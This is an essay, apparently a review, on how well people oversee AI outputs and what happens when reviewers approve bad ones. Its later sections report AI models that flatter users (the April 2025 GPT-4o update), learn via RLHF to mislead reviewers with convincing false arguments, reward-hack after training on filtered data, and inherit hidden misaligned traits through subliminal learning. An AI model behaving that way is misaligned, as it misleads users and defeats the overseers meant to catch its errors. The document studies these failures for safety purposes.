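People may also correct a recommendation more readily when they think a machine made it. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, describes an experiment by Goulas and colleagues, published in *PNAS Nexus*, in which education experts reviewed recommended grades for students' work. The recommendations were identical, but the researchers told some experts that an algorithm had made them and others that a human grader had. When a grade was harsher than the expert would have given, the expert raised it more if it was labeled as AI. Parker reports a gap 22% larger under that label but doesn't explain how the researchers measured it,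 so the direction of the effect is more informative than the figure.

Doctors who correct a machine more often don't necessarily correct it better, because those who distrust machines may also reject good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 ultrasound scans of the heart, half of which showed a severely narrowed aortic valve. Without help, they misdiagnosed the severe cases 20.6% of the time. The AI gave every severe case a high probability, but this rate fell only slightly when the cardiologists had its assistance. Most of the mistakes concerned one form of the disease, and the cardiologists kept making them with the AI's help.

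### When a person and a machine do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to improve performance where people were better than the AI and to reduce it where the AI was better. The combination also did worse in tasks that involved making a decision, as review does, than in tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing.

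Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and a machine on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 26 questions in a hundred, and the machine is right on 18 of those. A doctor who always accepts the machine's answer gets 90% right. To beat that, the doctor must choose the correct answer in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements, or about 69%. Choosing at random lowers the total to 85%. If the machine is right only 60% of the time, the doctor does better by ignoring it, unless they can choose correctly in more than 73% of disagreements.

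Reviewers therefore need to know when they are more likely to be right than the machine, which is a different skill from diagnosing patients. A trial by Goh and colleagues suggests that doctors often lack it. Doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* Medical Economics reports that an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA reached a similar conclusion: where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two together.

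Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for human oversight. The first requires the person and the AI together to beat the AI alone, and the second requires them only to do no worse than the person alone. Their participants did not meet the first standard when the AI was most reliable, or the second once it began to fail.

However, these results count every mistake equally, and a hospital should give more weight to dangerous ones. Suppose a doctor rejects ten sound treatment plans for every lethal one they stop. This lowers the share of correct decisions, but each needless rejection leads only to a second look, while a lethal plan can kill a patient. The doctor and model together could therefore be less accurate than the model alone and still be safer. The experiments above measured accuracy, so they don't show how well people stop the worst outputs.

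### Checking can mean doing the work again

The call workers in Pennsylvania were checking a number. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that human review suits the kind of tool that produced it. The tool does one narrow task with a known error rate, and a person decides whether its output makes sense in a wider context. They think this division of labour stops working when a language model writes the analysis itself.

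Relins and Birks give the example of a model that summarises a long case file for a police officer. The officer can find an error in the summary only by already knowing what it should contain, which makes the summary unnecessary, or by working that out from the file, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Relins and Birks therefore call it incoherent to promise both the full saving in time and meaningful human oversight.

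The argument is strongest for omissions. A doctor can spot the mistaken "once a day" in seconds because it is in the draft. If the draft leaves out a kidney result that makes methotrexate dangerous, the doctor has to read the patient's notes to find out. But checking an answer is often much quicker than producing one, and a doctor who reads only the draft can still catch some mistakes. The argument therefore shows that thorough review takes a lot of time, but not that review is incompatible with automation.

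Checking only the important outputs would save time, but Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can identify them in advance. An incident summary may look routine until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether somebody needs protection.

### More output than people can review

Software companies are already short of reviewers. Programmers submit each proposed change as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

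By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
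| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval doesn't prove careless reading, since a good change may need no comment. Reviewers also didn't simply approve whatever AI wrote. When He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

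Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) stayed about the same. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated 1.4 times, but output per developer rose faster, by 1.8 times. He and colleagues interpret the stable share as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is much weaker evidence that the missing human review was unnecessary, because the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. A revert also depends on somebody noticing the fault, which may take longer when fewer people read the code. He and colleagues point out that revert rates miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain.

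The company was keen on AI and didn't limit spending on it, so other companies may differ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. Someone other than the submitter reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. For the heaviest users of agents, the rate fell below 30%, or to 40% in repositories active throughout the study. This group's rate was only about 50% at the start of 2024, before coding agents came into use, so AI can't account for all of the difference.

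*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI for open-source projects, where outsiders can contribute code, closed without any explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although one would expect reviewers to look hardest at the work of people they know least.

Interviews with developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that the growing volume of code may motivate teams to use AI for review. In the paper's survey, 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% let it generate review comments on its own.

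Coding agents put similar pressure on their users when they ask for permission. Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of these requests, but the approval rate doesn't show what share of the harmful requests they failed to reject.

### Does reviewing wear away the skill it needs?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". The damage they describe lasts longer than tiredness, which a reviewer can recover from overnight.

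Their argument starts with the user of an agent, who has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them, so the user falls back on shortcuts, such as taking fluent writing as a sign of accuracy or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Because the agent does the underlying work, the user also gets less practice and loses some of the skill needed to judge that work. A beginner may never acquire that skill. When a rare failure comes, the user is poorly prepared for it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

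Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite is indirect, such as users' own reports and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A closer test is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), a study of clinics in Poland that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may also have changed, but the argument predicts this kind of drop.

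Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives the user pages to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. This second point is a forecast, and studies that followed the same reviewers for several years would be a better guide.

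Other critics hope that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller records of what the agent did, will help. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. However, a tired reviewer may not study an explanation, and a wrong explanation can mislead. Better software also won't make up for a reviewer spending the working day approving requests or not knowing the subject.

A more ambitious objection is that developers will make AI systems so reliably well-behaved that they need no oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this to be possible. Developers who try to do it by training on people's approval depend on the same reviewers, whose lapses can then affect the model.

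### Planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues recommend remedies that don't rely on reviewers noticing that their attention has slipped. Employers can enforce breaks, move people between assisted and unassisted work, and have them practise regularly without AI. They can also make sure that whoever approves an output doesn't benefit from approving it. If reviewers spend less and less time on each case while their approval rate stays the same, they may have stopped reading.

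Planting known errors gives more direct evidence. The hospital could insert a daily dose of methotrexate into some drafts and count how many of those drafts doctors sign. The software would then have to remove them, whether or not the doctor signed them, so that they didn't reach the pharmacy or the training set.

Planting bad drafts gives an estimate of the miss rate, which approval rates and reverts do not. If doctors sign 4 of 20 planted drafts, the estimate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. If they sign 80 of 400, the interval narrows to 16% to 24%. A hospital could collect 400 results across all its doctors fairly quickly, but testing each doctor that thoroughly would take a very long time.

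The estimate applies only to the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. Doctors might learn to look for wrong doses and still miss an omitted kidney result. Nobody can plant a harm the hospital's own experts wouldn't recognise. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could reuse the results to judge staff performance.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

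Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, education and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the system, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
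- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- intervene in its operation or stop it

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This resembles the arrangement with the doctor and the pharmacist.

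Companies don't have to meet these requirements yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

Article 14 concerns the use of a system, so it covers the action check but not the training check. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning while in use to reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into them. But it doesn't require a person to approve each output before the system learns from it.

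The Act asks overseers to be aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI and its weaknesses, and flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, also cautions that people do not always review AI-generated content effectively and consistently.

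Ben Green criticised rules of this kind before the EU adopted the Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies require. He argued that the policies can also do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. An agency can cite the human in charge as a reason to trust the system, and blame that person when the system goes wrong.

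Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all and to present evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. By that standard, the hospital would need to find out how many dangerous drafts its doctors sign before it could treat their signatures as a safeguard.

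## What happens when reviewers approve the wrong outputs?

When reviewers keep approving the same kind of bad output, training makes that output more common. DeepMind and OpenAI saw an early case in 2017, when they trained simulated robots on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI reported that one robot, which was supposed to grasp a ball, instead learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The people judging the clips saw a flat picture and couldn't tell how far away the hand was. OpenAI fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

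Presumably, some of the robot's clumsy early attempts happened to put the hand in front of the ball, people preferred those clips, and training reinforced the behavior. The robot didn't need any plan to deceive.

### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Suppose each score that a reviewer gives an output y has three parts:

score(y) = quality(y) + bias(y) + noise

The bias is the same every time reviewers see that kind of output, while the noise varies and averages zero. Averaging n independent scores shrinks the typical size of the noise in proportion to 1/√n but leaves the bias unchanged. A reward model fitted to enough scores therefore learns quality plus bias, and training favors the outputs where that sum is highest, such as blocking the camera, which had low quality but a large bias.

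The same thing happens when reviewers only accept or reject. Suppose 1% of treatment plans have a subtle flaw. One group of reviewers understands the flaw but gives the wrong verdict at random on 20% of all plans. By the odds formula, each round of filtering divides the odds of a flawed plan by four, so only about 0.016% of plans have the flaw after three rounds. A second group never notices the flaw, and approves every flawed plan and 95% of the sound ones. This group is wrong on only about 6% of plans, but it produces a more dangerous model than the first group does, because the share of flawed plans rises to 2.7% after 20 rounds.

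This doesn't make random mistakes harmless. Nothing averages them out in the action check, where a single slip can let a lethal dose through.

### Approval and agreement

People who rate answers often favor ones that agree with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by flattering them or going along with a false belief.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five of the assistants they tested, which are now several generations old. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, a model's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

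To test whether human ratings were partly to blame, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset in which crd-workers had picked the more helpful reply. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 traits, such as which reply was more truthful, and a statistical model used the labels to predict people's choices. No single trait changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of preference, and being truthful also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

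Researchers compared truthful corrections with persuasive false replies on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction in 95% of cases. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had chosen each false reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

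Training on these preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. Two kinds grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

A study from Meta makes the link to human ratings look even weaker. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user is often right, since the user's claim may be correct. They used a language model to grade how much replies from three datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

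| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd-workers; also used by Sharma and colleagues) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In two of the datasets, people rewarded agreement more when the user was right about the facts than when the user was wrong about a moral question. Chatbot Arena's voters did the opposite. The datasets differ in their questions, instructions and raters, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

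Reasonable approvals could still cause problems. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, reviewers are right to reward agreement, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that the model may learn a broader link between agreement and reward. It would then also agree with users who are wrong.

Sycophancy also has sources that involve no human approval, so a supplier with perfect reviewers might still have to deal with some of it. The Meta team trained a small model with automatic judges, whose grading instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising them produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often, though the team had picked values likely to have this effect. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by almost seven points across 14 models. According to *Sycophantic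 Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a model can also become more sycophantic because of which other model generated its preference data, even when the data look neutral.

### Wrong answers that pass review

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people get worse at spotting a model's mistakes after it has trained on approval. They had people review the model's work before and after RLHF.

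In the first task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own tests. In both tasks, reviewers earned more money for correct verdicts.

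The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Miss rate (wrong outputs approved) |
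|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three. The reviewers also kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on questions both before and after and spending slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

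Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. Its incorrect programs became harder to read, so reviewers relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

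Researchers widely cited this as evidence that ordinary training on approval produces misleading models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the training was ordinary. While trying to build on the work, they noticed that their copies of the question-answering model nearly always gave the same letter as their answer, whatever the question. The code cut each story off so early that GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as impossible to answer, and the reward model was never given the story. The question-answering model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't identify correct answers, so training could only teach the model to sound right.

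Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training on the general reward model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In another run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on several details of the set-up.

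Chandna and colleagues studied only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human review. Wen's team told them it had deliberately limited the information, because real reviewers can't check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead.

The dispute suggests that the hospital's contractors need the patients' notes to judge treatment plans. Without them, a contractor is in the same position as a reward model that isn't given the story, and may reward a plan for sounding right without being able to check whether it fits the patient.

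### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One well-documented case involved ratings from ordinary users of a commercial product, not paid reviewers. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

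OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI reports no test of the update without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much that signal contributed.

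Before the release, the offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company chose to give the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

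The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In a first statement, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward signal because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a trial that counts those ratings. The testers' impressions were vague, but they came from a different source. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

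### Approvals from tired reviewers

So far, the reviewers' bias has stayed the same while the model learned to exploit it. Mitchell and colleagues propose that the bias could also grow, in a loop:

1. People who supervise an agent for long periods get tired and lose track of what it is doing.
2. They approve plans quickly, especially fluent ones.
3. The developer counts these approvals as successes and trains on them.
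4. The agent produces more confident summaries and simpler plans, which are easy to skim.
5. People then have even less reason to read closely.

Nobody has to intend this. It can happen whenever a developer measures approval but wants careful approval.

Tired doctors drive the loop only if they are selective in the wrong way, since a doctor who signs everything simply stops filtering. Suppose half of the model's plans are short and half are long, and the long ones contain warnings that could help a reviewer spot a problem. If tired doctors approve 95% of the short plans and 80% of the long ones, short plans make up about 85% of the output after ten rounds. The next doctor then has fewer warnings to work with, even if well rested.

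There is evidence for some steps in the loop. The falling detection rates in Polish colonoscopy clinics suggest that people can lose skill when they work with AI, and the GPT-4o update shows that a developer can train on approval that rewards the wrong thing. But Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and do not report measuring all of it. Measuring the whole loop would require an experiment in which the same people review successive versions of a model, each trained on their earlier approvals, while someone else checks the outputs. A simpler first step, which they suggest, is to track whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire.

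### Judging after the results are known

Reviewers usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it, so they have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence the guess. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) delay the judgement until the reviewer has seen an outcome.

Let U be how well things turn out for the user. The two kinds of judgement are then

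- foresight: the average of U over what the reviewer expects after reading the advice
- hindsight: the average of U over outcomes from a separate simulation

Making the reviewer too optimistic can raise a model's foresight score but not its hindsight score, provided the simulator computes the facts without access to the model's advice. This is true even if the simulator is inaccurate.

Liang and colleagues tested this with a shopping assistant. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant can see which products have it. After training on immediate feedback, one model told the customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A model trained with hindsight said none of the televisions had it.

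They then recruited 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. Participants rated the assistant right after deciding, and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
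|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost the same, so a company that collected nothing else would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

The people in this study only tested the finished models. During training, a language model played the customer and gave all the feedback, and another simulation supplied the outcomes. Shopping also has unusually clear results. A customer soon finds out whether a television has 8K resolution, while a patient's liver damage may take months to appear and may have another cause. If the hospital waited for real outcomes before judging a recommendation, a bad one would already have harmed the patient. Delayed judgement can therefore improve the training check but can't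 replace the doctor's check before treatment.

Reviewing in hindsight also conflicts with MONA, in which the overseer's approval does not depend on observed outcomes. An agent that can tamper with results has more to gain from doing so when reviewers judge by results. Hindsight review therefore suits advice whose main danger is misleading the reader, while MONA suits agents that can change what the reviewer later observes.

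Learning how their decisions turned out might improve the reviewers as well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI. Participants received this feedback in only six of them. Some of the discouraging results on human review may therefore come from people who had no chance to learn when to trust the machine. Feedback helps most when it is accurate and prompt, so reviewers of shopping recommendations again stand to benefit more than reviewers of medical ones.

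### More time and more reviewers

Wen's run that rewarded true correctness gives some idea of what better judgement could achieve. The correct answers to the reading questions came from three to five people with no time limit, and the programs were checked with an average of 34 tests per problem. That is far more checking than most suppliers would pay for on every output. The study didn't compare reviewers of different ability or vary the time limit, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement a supplier could get from, say, giving reviewers ten extra minutes.

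Having several reviewers vote reduces random mistakes but makes a shared bias worse. If five reviewers each independently make mistakes on 20% of cases, their majority is wrong on about 6%. But if a certain kind of plan fools each of them 60% of the time, the majority approves it about 68% of the time.

Reviewers who use the same assistant are more likely to make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues looked at the questions that a model got wrong, where human correction matters most. Unaided committees of three answered 36.7% of these correctly, while committees whose members saw three candidate answers from the model, with reasons, answered 20.6% correctly. A second form of assistance, with a different model, showed a similar drop, from 36.2% to 21.8%. These comparisons were observational, but they suggest that a supplier should have at least some of its reviewers work without the model's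 help.

A second model is also an imperfect substitute for an independent person. In the same study, the errors of two leading models had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for the errors of people and a model. Critiques and debates between models are meant to make such help more useful.

### Auditing the approvals

Mitchell and colleagues would allow training on approval only if someone audits the approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality. After each round of training, the hospital's supplier could draw a random sample of approved plans and have pharmacists spend an hour checking each one against the patient's notes. If doctors' approval rises from 80% to 90% while the share of approved plans that the pharmacists find sound stays the same, the model has probably become better at getting approval but not at treating patients. Wen and colleagues could see this problem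 in their own models only because they had correct answers to compare with the reviewers' verdicts.

An audit can examine the training data too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting preference data by whether the user's claim is valid, then reweighting it so that the model isn't rewarded for agreeing with a user who needs correcting. They haven't yet shown that this produces a less sycophantic model.

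Automatic detectors are a less certain option. Wen and colleagues tried one that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the model that had learned through RLHF to mislead reviewers.

The supplier also has to keep the audit results out of the training signal. If the pharmacists' verdicts become rewards, the model can start to learn which errors the pharmacists miss, and the supplier loses its independent measure. Using the audit only to decide whether to release a version carries much less of this risk, because the supplier makes that choice a few times a year, while training adjusts the model thousands of times in a single run.

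## Does a model trained only on approved outputs keep to what was approved?

A model trained only on approved outputs does not necessarily keep to what was approved, even if the reviewers never make a mistake. Suppose the pharmacists catch every bad draft, so the training set contains only plans they would sign again. Training makes the model more likely to write those plans for those patients. Its plans for other patients depend on what it learned from the training set, and it could learn several different things from the same plans.

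For example, one model might write "once a week" for methotrexate because it has learned that a daily dose is toxic. Another might have learned to write "once a week" in any arthritis plan, whatever the drug. A third might write whatever dose the ward seems to expect. If all three give the approved plans the same probability, they have the same loss, so no one can tell them apart using the training set. Their outputs differ only when an arthritis patient needs a daily drug, or when a ward expects the wrong dose.

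Reviewing a random sample of live cases might eventually reveal which model the hospital has, but it doesn't affect which one the training produces. Experiments since 2025 suggest that the result of training depends partly on things a reviewer never sees, such as the instructions the model had when it wrote the drafts.

### Right answers, wrong reasoning

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues tried to produce a reward hacker from data that contained no hacks. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems in which one of the tests was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write code that treated the faulty case specially, which counted as a hack. The experiment had three steps:

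1. An instruction told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing its solution. It then hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers drew ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones, using another language model as the judge. The final set had just 146 answers, so Azarbal could check many by hand, and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed.
3. They deleted the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers.

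The trained model hacked significantly more often on new problems from the same source than it had before training. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training prompts, the hack rate fell, as one would expect after training on honest answers.

The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before its code. This reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the approved answers, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified one as wrong in 20%. In one answer, to a request for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, the reasoning considered a workaround for the faulty test, but the final code was correct. Training on these answers with the instruction removed taught the model to reason this way without being told to.

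Training on the same data also increased hacking in the larger GPT-4o. It reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, but every model hacked more after this training than after training with the instruction left in. One commenter suggested that models learn two things from the data: to consider hacking and not to do it. If so, a model that already considers hacking would learn only not to do it.

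Alex Turner, who proposed the experiment, takes it as support for his view that training reinforces the computation behind an output, not just the output. Another commenter argued more cautiously that the gradient favours whatever change most easily makes the approved text more likely, and that this may involve a different computation from the one that first produced the text.

Several readers asked for a training run on the code alone, without the reasoning, to test the explanation directly. One guessed that most of the effect would disappear. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this run would be valuable. They had seen the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

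I think the result still matters for ordinary suppliers because they could easily reproduce the set-up by accident. A supplier might tell its model to keep plans short so that wards sign them quickly, then leave that instruction out of the training set to save space. Even if the pharmacists approved only sound plans, the next model might still shorten plans to get them signed quickly. Rejecting answers with suspicious reasoning might help, but it could also teach a model to leave that reasoning out of what it writes.

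### Traits that a reader can't find

Removing the reasoning might not be enough either. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a "student" model can pick up a trait by training on data written by a "teacher" model, even when the data have no visible connection to the trait.

A teacher model continued lists of numbers under an instruction to love a particular animal or tree, such as owls. A filter discarded any reply containing anything except numbers and separators. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, trained on the remaining lists without that instruction. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that the student, when asked about its favourites, named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

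A love of owls is harmless, but the researchers also used a misaligned teacher that tended to give harmful answers. They removed numbers with negative associations from its lists. The student still produced harmful outputs, even though a pharmacist reading the filtered lists would have found nothing to reject.

The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, and there is a mathematical reason for this. Let θ be the parameters that both start with, and suppose the teacher has moved a small distance to θ + Δ. On any input, its outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how much each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

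Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

Because a square can't be negative, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction whatever the inputs are about, unless the teacher's change leaves these outputs unchanged. If Δ was itself a training step towards outputs that favour owls, a small enough step by the student makes its outputs favour owls more too. A student with different parameters has a different J, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

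*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the proof covers only the first step, near the shared starting point. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed a small network through its whole training. The teacher had learned to read handwritten digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to match three teacher outputs unrelated to digits. It then read digits with 55% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

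The overlap with the digit-reading direction was tiny (average cosine 0.0075) but positive on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the three outputs as well as before. They could do this only because they knew which trait to look for.

Filtered fine-tuning often meets the condition about a shared model. If the model trains on its own drafts, written under the same instructions, Δ is zero and this route adds no new trait, though it doesn't remove an old one. But in the loop Zelikman and colleagues used, the original model trains on the latest model's attempts, so Δ is nonzero after the first round. Δ is also nonzero when a supplier collects drafts from a copy it has adapted for another customer.

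### How fragile is the effect?

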